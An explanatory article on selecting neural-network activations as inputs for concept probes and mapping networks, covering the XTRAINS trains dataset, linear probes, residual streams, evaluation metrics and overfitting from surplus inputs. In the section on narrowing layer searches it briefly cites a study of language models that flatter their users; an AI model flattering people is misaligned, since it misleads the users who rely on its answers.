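# Choosing which neural activations to feed into concept-mapping networks, and what poor choices cost

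## Hidden activations, concepts and the networks that link them

A mapping network is a small neural network attached to a larger, trained one. It takes numbers from inside the larger network and predicts whether a property that people have a word for is present in the picture or text being processed. For example, if the larger network sorts pictures of trains, a mapping network might detect whether the train has an empty wagon. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021), at NOVA University Lisbon, proposed these classifiers under that name in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*. They call the larger network the main network, and attaching a mapping network doesn't change it.

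Mapping networks are needed because neural networks don't label the information they store. A main network that classifies trains almost perfectly holds thousands of real numbers, with none marked "empty wagon". A mapping network translates some of those numbers into concepts people use. Someone has to choose which numbers to give it, and a poor choice makes it miss concepts or detect ones that aren't there.

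### Layers and activations

Neural networks consist of arithmetic units called neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with each new picture or sentence. Neurons at the same depth form a layer, and the layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

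Many image classifiers are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the picture and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. Each filter produces one grid of activations, called a channel. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, list the sizes for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. A late stage has 1,024 channels of 14 × 14 activations, about 200,000 numbers for one picture, and the final stage has 2,048 channels of 7 × 7, about 100,000. Deeper layers have more channels and coarser grids, but each grid position still corresponds to a region of the picture.

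Convolutional networks often end in dense layers, in which every neuron takes in all the outputs of the previous layer. A dense layer's activations have no spatial arrangement and form a vector, a plain list of numbers. A convolutional layer's activations form a grid, but a classifier that takes vectors can still use them if the grid is flattened. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) do this in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, producing one vector of length width × height × channels.

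Transformers, the design behind current language models, arrange their activations differently. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Every layer then computes an update and adds it to that vector. Because each layer adds to its input and does not replace it, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, researchers call the running vector the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step at layer ℓ as

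h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update

where h(ℓ) is the vector for one token after layer ℓ. The attention update brings in information from other tokens. The feed-forward update works on each token alone. According to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

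With this layout, anyone attaching a detector has to choose a token as well as a layer. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so a 100-token text gives 9,600 residual-stream vectors to choose from, all with the same number of entries. Choosing single entries of the stream makes less sense than choosing single neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that the stream has no privileged basis. Rotating it, along with all the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so an individual entry need not stand for anything.

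The sources differ on whether information added to the stream lasts. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* treats the additive structure as a guarantee that earlier information survives. Elhage and colleagues are rightly more careful, because a later layer can cancel what an earlier one added by adding its negative. They found hints that some neurons and attention heads do this, which frees up room in the stream. A concept that is easy to detect in the middle of a model may therefore be harder to detect near the end.

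### Concepts and the trains dataset

In this field, a concept is a property that people define and that an input either has or lacks. Researchers usually specify it with examples. To define "curly", Kim and colleagues suggest a set of pictures of hairstyles and textures, and some of their experiments used as few as 30 images from a search engine. The same approach works for text. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes detectors for language models that learn from sentences with and without the concept. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that this method can only find concepts that someone thought to look for and defined precisely enough to label.

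Natural photographs make those labels messy, so the Lisbon group generated its own images. *Explainable Abstract Trains Dataset* (de Sousa Ribeiro, Krippahl and Leite, 2020) describes XTRAINS, a collection of 500,000 computer-generated images of 152 × 152 pixels. The images are based on toy trains that Larson and Michalski devised in the 1970s for machine learning research. Each shows a locomotive with up to four wagons against a random fragment of a photograph. A wagon with circles on it is a passenger car, one with other shapes is a freight wagon, and one without shapes is an empty wagon. Some differences are small, such as that between a long wagon (34 pixels) and an ordinary one (24 pixels). The generator also tilts the trains by up to 30 degrees and leaves out up to a tenth of their pixels.

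Each image carries 39 yes-or-no labels, among them EmptyWagon, PassengerTrain and LongTrain. Some labels come directly from the program that drew the trains, and the rest follow logically from an ontology, so no human annotator was needed. An ontology is a formal vocabulary of concepts with statements about how they relate. In this one, any train with at least two freight wagons is a FreightTrain, and any train with at least two long wagons, or at least three wagons of any length, is a LongTrain. There are also three target types.

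| Target type | Definition in the ontology | What the picture shows |
|---|---|---|
| TypeA | WarTrain or EmptyTrain | A double-walled wagon and a wagon with a circle (possibly the same one); or nothing but empty wagons |
| TypeB | PassengerTrain or LongFreightTrain | A long wagon with a circle, or two wagons with circles; or a train that is both a LongTrain and a FreightTrain |
| TypeC | RuralTrain or MixedTrain | An empty wagon and a loaded one, with no long wagons; or an empty wagon, a passenger car and a freight wagon together |

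De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained three main networks on these pictures, one for each type. All three are convolutional networks that end in dense layers and a single output neuron, but their architectures differ. Each learned from 25,000 images, half of them of its type, and reached an accuracy of about 99% on 10,000 test images. During training, each network received only the label for its own type, not the EmptyWagon label or any statement from the ontology. If a layer's activations carry information about empty wagons, that information came from the picture and was not lost in the layers up to that point.

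The ontology also determines which concepts would be useful for a given network to represent. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite call a concept relevant to a main network if it can help establish the network's output. Formally, a concept is relevant if there is some set of facts about a train from which the ontology does not yet entail the output, and adding the concept makes the output follow without creating a contradiction. For example, if a train is known to be a FreightTrain, adding that it is a LongTrain implies that it is a LongFreightTrain and hence TypeB, so LongTrain is relevant to the TypeB network. Whether a wagon has an open roof is not relevant to any of the three networks, which makes it a useful control.

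### Linear probes, concept activation vectors and mapping networks

A probe is any classifier that learns to predict a concept from a main network's activations. Alain and Bengio introduced the linear kind for studying hidden layers. They fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer and compared it to a thermometer, an instrument that takes a reading without disturbing the thing it measures. Their probes predicted the main network's own output classes, but they noted that other labels would work as well. For a yes-or-no concept, a linear probe computes

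p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the vector of activations, w holds one learned weight per activation, b is a learned offset, and σ maps w · h + b to a value between 0 and 1. The probe predicts that the concept is present when w · h + b is above zero, so it divides the space of possible activations with a flat boundary.

Kim and colleagues use the same kind of classifier to measure a concept's influence on the main network. They train it to separate a concept's examples from random ones in a single layer, then keep only the direction perpendicular to the boundary, which they call a concept activation vector, or CAV. For a linear probe, that direction is w. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) states this explicitly and treats the vector as a summary of the probe. Kim and colleagues move the activations of a zebra picture a tiny step along the "striped" direction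 and calculate whether the main network's score for "zebra" rises. The share of zebra pictures for which it rises is the concept's score for that class. Two random sets of pictures also yield a vector, so they retrain the classifier against many random sets, typically 500, and discard concepts whose scores are inconsistent.

Researchers differ on whether CAVs count as probes. In their survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) separate the two because a CAV comes from a two-way linear classifier, while probes usually sort inputs into several classes. Sharkey and colleagues count CAVs as a form of probing. The broader usage is more convenient, since both methods run labelled examples through the main network, collect activations and fit a classifier.

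A mapping network is also a probe, but it need not be linear and can take input from more than one layer. The activations it receives are its input set. In the basic experiments on the trains, the input set was all the activations that entered or came out of the dense part of the main network, which numbered between 10,464 and 10,608 depending on the network.

A linear probe cannot represent every rule, because its decision boundary is flat. For example, one activation might equal 1 when the train has a passenger car and 0 otherwise, another might do the same for freight wagons, and the concept might hold when exactly one of the two is present. A linear probe with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b would need w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0 for the two positive cases, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The negative cases, with neither or both present, require b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which add up to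 w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No weights and bias satisfy both, but a network with even a small hidden layer can represent the rule.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite go further and hold that linear combinations are in general insufficient for the concepts of an ontology. Their experiments do little to establish this, because they tried two designs but reported one accuracy per concept without separating them. One design had three layers of 10, 5 and 1 neurons, and the other had a single neuron, which is a linear probe. How often the extra layers are needed depends on how the main network arranges its information, which cannot be inferred from a concept's logical form.

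That arrangement is easy to confuse with the information itself. A concept is encoded in a layer if the activations carry information about it, and readable if a given kind of probe can recover it. Alain and Bengio illustrate the gap with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the same image file in hexadecimal code. The printout lacks nothing, but only the photograph would warn a person in time. For a network whose layers run in a plain chain, they cite a theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality. If Y is computed from X, and Z from Y alone, then

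I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Applied to a concept and two successive layers, it means that the later layer can never carry more information about the concept than the earlier one. If encoding were all that mattered, the raw pixels would be the best input set every time. Deeper layers are worth reading because the computation so far may have put the concept into a form that a small classifier can pick up.

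A very flexible probe can read more of the information that activations encode. But as Sharkey and colleagues note, an arbitrarily powerful probe measures only mutual information, and even a modest one detects correlation. A probe's success therefore does not establish that the main network uses the concept.

### Scoring a detector, and the choice of what it reads

Probes output a score, and someone must set a threshold above which the score counts as a detection. Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, depends on that threshold. Suppose three pictures with an empty wagon score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two without one score 0.6 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 gets three of the five right, and a threshold of 0.3 gets four. ROC AUC, a measure common in this literature, needs no threshold because it depends only on how the scores are ranked. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example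 scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Here, five of the six such pairs are in the right order, so the ROC AUC is about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ROC AUC is also harder to inflate when a concept is rare. If only one picture in twenty has the concept, a detector that always outputs "no" is 95% accurate but has a ROC AUC of 0.5. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite report plain accuracy, which is reasonable because they test on balanced sets, where guessing is right about half the time.

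Once the main network is fixed, a concept is chosen and labelled examples are at hand, someone must still decide which activations the detector will read. The detector's score depends heavily on this choice. It also depends on the probe's design and training data. Earlier research paid little attention to the training data, according to *On the Performance of Concept Probing* (de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite, 2025). *Concept Probing* (2025), by the same three researchers, describes performance as "highly dependent" on the representations that a probe reads, and finding the right layer as an essential task. The candidates range from a few neurons to a whole layer or several layers together, and the best choice for EmptyWagon may differ from the best choice for LongTrain.

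## How a mapping network is attached to a layer and trained

Suppose someone wants to detect EmptyWagon from one dense layer of the TypeA network. They run labelled pictures through the network, record the layer's activations for each picture, and train a separate classifier, the mapping network, on those activations.

### Recording the activations

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues write the training set for a probe as

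D = { (f_u(x_i), c_i) }

where x_i is a picture, u is the list of neurons to read, f_u(x_i) is the vector of their activations for that picture, and c_i is the concept label, 1 for present and 0 for absent. The pictures themselves are not in the set. A mapping network never receives a pixel, and the labels are all that defines "empty wagon" for it.

A few wrong labels do limited damage. When de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues randomly flipped 20% of the training labels, accuracy fell by 9.3% on average, relative to training on clean labels. It fell much faster once they flipped more than 30%. Real labelling mistakes did more harm. In a widely used collection of bird photographs, 18.2% of the labels for the concepts they probed were wrong, nearly always because an annotator had marked an absent feature as present. Training on those labels lowered accuracy by 13.1%. Random errors partly cancel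 out, but these were nearly all in the same direction, which pushed the detector toward false alarms.

The pictures used to train the mapping network can come from the main network's own training set. In tests on the trains and on German traffic signs, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of accuracy even when every training picture was reused, although a network could respond differently to pictures it has already learned from.

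Each picture then goes through the main network once, as it would in ordinary use, in what engineers call a forward pass. During the pass, a few lines of code copy the outputs of the chosen layer. Agafonov and Ponomarev's *RevelioNN* describes a software library that does this for convolutional yes-or-no classifiers written in PyTorch, a common programming framework. According to their earlier paper, *Ontology Concept Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, the method can be used on a network trained by a third party, even if nobody can alter it or has enough data to retrain it. However, the user must be able to read the network's activations, which usually isn't possible when a company offers the model only as a web service.

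The builder also has to switch the main network to evaluation mode, because the train classifiers contain dropout and batch-normalisation layers. Dropout turns off random neurons during training, so leaving it on would give different activations for the same picture each time. Batch normalisation keeps running averages of the activations during training, and if these kept updating, the main network would slowly change even though its weights stayed fixed.

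### What to copy from a layer

A "layer" in a modern network is usually several operations in a row, each with its own output. A typical one computes weighted sums, normalises them, and applies a fixed function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite took all their values from batch-normalisation layers. Once training is over, such a layer computes, for each neuron,

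y = γ(x − μ)/s + β

where μ and s are the average and spread stored during the main network's training, and γ and β are learned constants. Reading y in place of x makes no difference to which rules a linear probe can represent. A weight w on y does the same work as a weight wγ/s on x, and the probe's offset absorbs the rest. Training does go more smoothly when all the inputs have similar scales. ReLU matters more, because once it has turned both −3 and −0.2 into zero, no probe can tell them apart.

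The builder can put the activations on a common scale if the main network doesn't. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, subtract each activation's mean and divide by its standard deviation. They compute both from the training examples only, because including the test examples would leak information about them into the detector.

The simpler mapping network in Agafonov and Ponomarev's library has one input per activation, so it flattens a convolutional layer's grid. For the final stage of ResNet-50, that means about 100,000 inputs. Averaging each channel over all its positions would reduce this to 2,048, but it would lose where in the picture each pattern appears, keeping only how strongly. For example, one train might have a long empty wagon and a short wagon with a circle, while another has the circle in its long wagon. Only the second meets the "long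 wagon with a circle" condition for a PassengerTrain, but the two could have nearly the same channel averages unless some channel already responds to the combination.

Flattening keeps the positions but gives each one its own weights. If most of the empty wagons in the training pictures are on the left, the mapping network learns little about empty wagons on the right. Agafonov and Ponomarev offer a second design for reading many layers at once. It starts with a 1 × 1 convolution, which computes the same weighted sums of the channels at every grid position, and then averages the results over the grid. They report that this design takes the picture's two-dimensional structure into account and makes overfitting much less likely. The claim about overfitting is more plausible than the one about structure. If nothing non-linear sits between the convolution and the averaging, the result is the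 same as averaging each channel first and then taking the weighted sums, so this design also loses the positions.

Many image classifiers also have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. A mapping network can use the block's activations from before or after this addition. Ponomarev and Agafonov used those from after the addition in ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50.

### Streams and tokens in a language model

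A similar choice arises with transformers. Each block produces at least three candidate vectors per token: the attention update, the feed-forward update (often called the MLP output), and the residual stream after the block adds both.

Diera and Scherp trained probes on all three. They took word pairs from WordNet, a lexical database of English, with 1,000 pairs for each of five categories. The second word was a synonym of the first, its opposite, a more general term, a more specific term, or an unrelated word. They put every pair into three neutral sentences, such as "A and B are connected", and kept the words in the training and test sets separate. A linear probe then predicted each pair's category from the activations of one block. The main networks were Pythia-70M, with 6 layers, GPT-2, with 12, and Llama 3.1 8B, with 32.

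Probes that read the residual stream did best overall. Those that read only the attention or MLP output mostly scored lower, with the widest gap for synonyms. The one exception was pairs whose second word is more specific, such as "dog" and "beagle", for which the attention output beat the residual stream in Pythia and GPT-2 but not in Llama. The MLP output was modestly better than the attention output in Llama, and the two were about level in the smaller models.

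The stream's lead is expected, because it carries the running total, whereas an update contains only what one layer has just added. If an early layer detects that two words are opposites, later updates needn't repeat that information. The residual stream is therefore a sensible default for detecting a concept, and the separate updates are more useful for finding which component computes it. However, this evidence comes from linear probes and covers only one family of concepts, relations between two words.

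The builder must also turn a text of many tokens into one vector. In these models, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses the last token's vector to represent a sentence when probing for personality traits. Diera and Scherp instead average the vectors of all the tokens.

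*What are They Thinking?* compares averaged token activations with the last token's activations on short texts with and without ambition as a theme. In Llama-3-8B, the average gave higher accuracy in most layers, though the gap was narrower in the deeper ones. But the average also reached 87% at the embedding layer, where the model has only looked up a vector for each token. The last token's accuracy was near chance there and reached 91% at layer 15, in the middle of the model. A high score from averaged activations may therefore reflect the vocabulary of the labelled examples and depend little on the main network's computation.

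The result reversed on longer texts. The same researchers generated 50 stories per concept, each with 32 sentences, put the concept only in the 11th and 22nd sentences, and ran the probes after every word. The last-token probe's output, averaged over the stories, rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell back afterwards. The running-average probe did not show this pattern. If all the sentences are equally long, the 11th makes up one eleventh of the average when it ends, and the 22nd only one twenty-second. The last token is the better choice for monitoring a long conversation.

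An average also includes words unrelated to the concept. When Diera and Scherp tested their Llama probes on a new sentence, "A occurs with B", accuracy averaged over all layers fell from 0.72 to 0.47. Accuracy at the best layer held up, so they concluded that the information was still present but the probes' calibration had worsened. Training on more varied wording might have prevented some of the drop.

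### Training and testing the classifier

Once the activations are recorded, the main network has no further part in training. Let a be the vector of recorded activations for one picture. The larger of de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite's two designs, with layers of 10, 5 and 1 neurons, computes

h₁ = ReLU(W₁a + b₁)

h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂)

p = σ(w₃ · h₂ + b₃)

Here h₁ holds ten numbers, h₂ holds five, and p is the estimated probability that the concept is present. The W's and w₃ are learned weights, and the b's are learned offsets. The function σ is the sigmoid from the linear-probe formula. The smaller design, a single neuron, is a linear probe. The two designs differ in what they can represent because of ReLU, without which the three layers would reduce to one weighted sum.

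Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy, a measure of how far p is from the label c:

L = −c log p − (1 − c) log(1 − p)

For a picture with an empty wagon, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30, so confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite used Adam, a standard optimisation method that adapts the step size for each weight, with a learning rate of 0.001.

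The training program works backwards from the loss through the mapping network's layers to find which way to move each weight. It stops at a, because the entries of a are stored numbers and there is nothing further back to adjust. If the corrections continued into the main network, they would train that network on the concept, and a good score would no longer show that the concept had been readable beforehand. Using stored numbers also saves work, since one set of recordings can serve for every concept that the pictures have labels for.

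Each mapping network learned from 800 pictures. Another 200 served as a validation set, and training stopped after 15 rounds without improvement on it. The reported accuracy came from 1,000 separate test pictures. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite repeated this 20 times with different balanced samples and averaged the results. With 1,000 test pictures, an accuracy of 95% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points in a single run. The later experiments by de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues used only five repetitions and, for some datasets, only 100 test images. With 100 images, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 3 points per run, so a small difference between two layers is weak evidence that one is better.

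Ponomarev and Agafonov compared the two designs separately, using nine main networks, with three architectures for each of the three train types. The 10-5-1 network detected concepts more reliably, as measured by ROC AUC, but they don't quantify the gap. The single neuron was enough for most relevant concepts if its input came from a suitable layer. They caution that very complex mapping networks would need more labelled data.

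The Lisbon group has since moved to a simpler mapping network with one hidden layer of ten neurons. The training loss includes a penalty of 0.001 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes unhelpful weights toward zero. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found that this network was significantly more accurate than four other kinds of probe on seven of eight main networks. But it could take inputs from several layers, while each of the other probes used only one, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to its design.

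A probe can reach high accuracy on new pictures by computing most of the concept itself rather than reading it from the main network's activations. *What are They Thinking?* checks for this by retraining its probes with random labels, and separately with activations from random tokens. Accuracy fell to around 50% both times, as it should if the probes depend on a real link between activations and concept. Another common check, which *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes and extends, is to compare the main network with a copy that has random weights. If a probe does just as well on the copy, the main network's training has contributed nothing to the result.

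De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also checked which parts of a picture their detectors responded to. They slid a grey square across the image, ran each altered version through the main network, and recorded the mapping network's output. In one example, a passenger-car detector's output dropped when the square covered the wagon with the circle. In another, a train had two long wagons, and the long-wagon detector's output dropped only when the square overlapped both. They made 1,200 maps this way and could make sense of 94% of them. That is encouraging, but they judged the maps by eye and already knew which concept each one was supposed to show.

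### Fewer labels than training on the pictures

A mapping network is worth training only if it works better than an ordinary image classifier trained to recognise empty wagons. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite compared the two. From each main network they took the four relevant concepts that their mapping networks had detected most accurately, twelve cases in all. For each case they trained mapping networks on the activations and convolutional networks on the pictures, with varying numbers of labelled examples up to about 1,000. They used a fifth of the examples for validation, to choose between the two mapping designs and among 22 convolutional designs. The mapping networks usually performed better, and their advantage was largest when labels were scarce.

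The convolutional networks had a harder task because they had to learn, from a few hundred pictures, both to find a tilted wagon against a photographic background and to tell whether it was empty. The main network had already learned to find wagons from its 25,000 training pictures, so the mapping network only had to combine the results. A later measurement supports this explanation. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues trained a linear classifier on raw pixels and got 52% accuracy on the train concepts, hardly better than guessing. The same test gave 84% on traffic signs, where many concepts are plain colours and shapes, so a main network can add less there.

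Probes can be trained with very few labels. Across their datasets, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found that accuracy on relevant concepts began to level off at around 200 training examples. With 250 examples, about 0.8% of the number the main network had needed, probes reached 97.3% of their best accuracy on average.

The comparison with convolutional networks is somewhat biased toward the mapping networks. The twelve cases were those in which mapping networks had already done best. The convolutional networks also learned only from the pictures of trains, and would probably have needed fewer labels if they had started from a network trained on other images. The main network's training pictures needed labels too, though only for the train type. This extra labeling isn't needed when the main network already exists, and explaining an existing network is the usual reason for building a mapping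 network.

The saving also depends on whether the concept is relevant to the main network's task. For concepts that were not, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found that probes needed more examples and were still much less accurate. The clearest case is the open-roof wagon, the control concept, which de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite couldn't extract from any of their main networks.

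## Why most activations are left out, and how the rest are usually picked

Feeding every activation in the main network into a mapping network is rarely practical, even though adding activations never removes information about a concept. The mapping network would have far more parameters than a few hundred labelled examples can determine, the recordings would take up a lot of space, and comparing different input sets would mean training a new network for each one.

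### Parameters, storage and training runs

Most of a mapping network's parameters are in its first layer, where every neuron has a separate weight for every input. With n inputs, the design with layers of 10, 5 and 1 neurons has

(10n + 10) + (50 + 5) + (5 + 1) = 10n + 71

parameters. The dense part of the TypeA network supplies 10,480 activations, which makes 104,871 parameters. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite had 800 training pictures to set them with, or one picture for every 131 parameters.

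Convolutional layers are much larger. For a standard input picture of 224 × 224 pixels, the first residual stage of ResNet-18 outputs 64 channels of 56 × 56, or 200,704 activations. A mapping network that takes them all as input needs about two million first-layer weights. At 4 bytes per activation, recording that stage for 1,000 pictures takes about 0.8 GB.

Language models have narrower layers but more of them. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B has 64 layers and a residual stream with 5,120 entries. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a model needs an outside tool for a task. It also counts the embedding layer, which brings the total to 65 vectors per token.

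| Input set | Activations per example | Parameters of a 10-5-1 network | Storage for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeA network, dense part | 10,480 | 104,871 | 0.04 GB |
| ResNet-18, first residual stage | 200,704 | 2,007,111 | 0.8 GB |
| Qwen3-32B, one layer, last token | 5,120 | 51,271 | 0.02 GB |
| Qwen3-32B, all 65 layers, last token | 332,800 | 3,328,071 | 1.3 GB |
| Qwen3-32B, all 65 layers, every token of a 100-token text | 33,280,000 | 332,800,071 | 133 GB |

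De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite mention memory as a reason even the dense part may be too much to read. An ordinary computer can easily hold one layer's activations for a thousand pictures. Storage becomes an obstacle when someone keeps the activations for every token of every text, or records many layers for tens of thousands of pictures.

The number of training runs depends on how many alternatives the builder wants to compare. A layer sweep trains one probe per layer for each concept, so sweeping the 65 layers of Qwen3-32B for 11 concepts takes 715 runs. At ten seconds each, they take about two hours, or 40 hours if the builder repeats everything 20 times to average out random variation. Ponomarev and Agafonov try to reduce the number of runs in such a sweep because an ontology can contain many concepts.

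Testing every combination of layers is impractical. Each of L layers can be in or out of the input set, so there are 2^L possible sets (including the empty one). For 65 layers that is about 3.7 × 10^19, and a computer that trained a thousand probes per second would need more than a billion years to test them all for a single concept. If the choice is among the 10,480 single activations in the dense part of the TypeA network, the number of possible sets has over 3,000 digits.

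*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), a study of language models that flatter their users, describes narrowing the search by testing all combinations of just the last 30% of layers. Gemma-2-2B, one of the two models studied, has 26 layers, which give about 67 million combinations, while the last eight give 256. But the description can't be quite right, because the nine layers selected for this model run from layer 5 to layer 24.

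### Why surplus inputs can lower accuracy

A probe with more weights than training examples can fit its labels even if the activations are unrelated to them. A linear probe on the dense part of the TypeA network has 10,480 weights, so requiring a particular score for each of 800 training pictures gives 800 equations in 10,480 unknowns. Unless one picture's activations are an exact linear combination of the others', these equations have a solution for any labels, even random ones. High accuracy on the training pictures is therefore no evidence that the probe detects the concept.

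Chance patterns are easy to find among so many inputs. An activation that is unrelated to empty wagons, and is high in half the pictures and low in the rest, will match the EmptyWagon label in about 50% of 800 pictures, give or take 1.8 points. But the best of 10,000 such activations will match about 57% of the time, or about 64% with only 200 pictures. Training can't distinguish this chance match from a weak but real signal, so it overfits by giving the activation some weight, which adds noise to the output for every new picture.

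The size of the effect is easiest to calculate for a very simple probe, which weights each activation by the difference between its average on positive examples and its average on negative ones. Suppose one activation is useful. Its average is m when the concept is present and −m when it is absent, and it varies around those averages with a standard deviation of 1. Another d activations are independent noise with the same spread. After training on n examples, half of them positive, the probe's accuracy on new examples is approximately

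Φ( m² / √(m² + d/n) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. With m = 2 and no surplus inputs, the probe is right 97.7% of the time. If it also reads 10,479 irrelevant activations and has 800 training examples, accuracy falls to about 83%, and with 200 examples to about 70%. With 500 irrelevant activations and 800 examples it stays near 97%. What matters is the ratio d/n, so a builder can either leave activations out or label more examples.

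Surplus inputs do less harm than this when they are real activations, because few of those are pure noise. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite compared mapping networks given all the activations in the dense part with ones given a smaller set chosen by a search procedure. For WarTrain in the TypeA network, accuracy rose from 97.2% with 10,480 inputs to 99.3% with four. For MixedTrain in the TypeC network, it rose from 94.8% to 97.5% with 14. But the smaller set was better in only seven of the twelve cases and slightly worse in the other five, and the average gain was about 0.3 percentage points.

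In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, probes that received all the layers at once beat probes on the middle or last layer in all six language models. On Qwen3-32B, the ROC AUC was 0.952 with all 65 layers, 0.921 with the middle one and 0.916 with the last. This result is consistent with the formula. If the added activations carry signals of their own and their noise is independent, their squared separations add to m², and accuracy improves as long as that gain outweighs the rise in d/n. So a large input set can help, but it lowers accuracy when most of what it adds is irrelevant to the concept and labels are scarce.

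In *On the Performance of Concept Probing*, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether probes get worse as main networks grow. For the trains, they kept the convolutional part of each main network and retrained wider or narrower dense layers. For the traffic signs, they retrained the entire network at different sizes. They used only versions whose accuracy at the main task was within 1.5% of the original's. The largest versions raised probe accuracy by 1.8% on average, although they had expected the additional neurons to be mostly redundant and accuracy to stay level or fall slightly. Shrinking the small train networks lowered probe accuracy by 3.9%, possibly because those networks had to compress their information into fewer neurons.

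This shows that probing remains workable on large networks, but it is an imperfect test of the effect of surplus inputs. A wider main network may also arrange its information differently, so the gain could come from activations being easier to read rather than from there being more of them.

### What more and better labels can do

More labels are the obvious remedy for overfitting, but Sharkey and colleagues note that building a data set for a single concept may take substantial human effort. Sometimes there are also too few examples to label. Of the 11,788 pictures in the bird collection that de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues used, only 289 are labeled as having a needle-shaped bill, so a balanced set can't have more than 578 pictures. Correcting the labels for 11 attributes meant checking up to 2,000 pictures for each.

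*On the data requirements of probing* (2022) offers a way to estimate how many examples are enough, using generalization bounds, which are results from learning theory that limit how far a classifier's accuracy on new data can fall below its training accuracy. For image classifiers, the levelling-off that de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues measured at around 200 examples is a more direct guide. Most of their probes read whole layers and so have many parameters, which would suggest a later levelling-off.

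Part of the explanation may be regularisation, a general term for weight penalties like the one in the Lisbon group's newer mapping networks. It discourages a probe from relying on weak patterns, many of which are accidental. In the same experiments, the two kinds of probe with such a penalty, ridge classifiers and mapping networks, did better on average than the others. The ridge classifier also gained least when the training set grew from 500 to 1,000 examples, as expected if the penalty was already providing some of the benefit of more data. When a large input set can't be avoided, it makes sense to at least penalise the weights.

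Extra inputs do more harm when some labels are wrong. For the simple probe above, flipping a share q of the labels at random multiplies the measured difference between positive and negative examples by 1 − 2q, which has the same effect on accuracy as multiplying the number of examples by (1 − 2q)². With 20% of the labels wrong, 500 examples give the same accuracy as about 180 clean ones. With 30% wrong, they match 80 clean examples, and with 40% wrong, only 20.

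The calculation fits the steep drop that de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues saw beyond 30% wrong labels. It probably understates the harm at lower levels. Their 9.3% loss with 20% wrong labels seems too large for a cut from 500 examples to 180, since accuracy is nearly level from 200 upward. Their probes were more flexible than the one in the calculation, and a flexible probe can memorize individual wrong labels.

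### Choosing by habit

Since nobody can try every input set, most researchers start from a convention. In their basic experiments, De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite use activations from the dense layers. This is sensible in their networks because dense neurons can combine information from the whole image and are far fewer than convolutional activations. But the convention doesn't apply well to networks such as ResNet-18, whose only dense layer produces the output.

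The same group's later experiments used a different rule for each network design. For the train networks, they probed the output of the convolutional part and each hidden dense layer. In the traffic-sign network, they took every fourth of its 17 residual layers. In the ResNets, they used only the first and last blocks of the final stage, because earlier activations "seemed to not yet capture the probed concepts". For a vision transformer, they took the attention and feed-forward outputs of the last block. They wanted representative layers so that their averages wouldn't depend on a single one, but someone who wanted the best detector for one concept would have to test more layers.

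Other work on images uses one fixed set of activations for every concept. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained linear classifiers on "ResNet18 features" to test whether concepts are easier to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain, such as "bed" for "bedroom". In computer vision, "ResNet18 features" usually means the penultimate layer, whose 512 numbers go straight into the final classifier. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which rewards ranking positive examples near the top, adjusted to make rare and common concepts comparable. The median score was 7.6% for a widely used set of concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For the bird pictures, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

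Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that many concepts are too hard to learn to be used in explanations. Their choice of activations may account for part of this difficulty. Training shapes the layer just before the output most directly for telling classes apart, and a small object could be easier to detect from an earlier layer. They also tried features from a network trained on scenes and saw no significant difference. That makes it less likely that their main network was unsuitable, but they may still not have picked the best layer.

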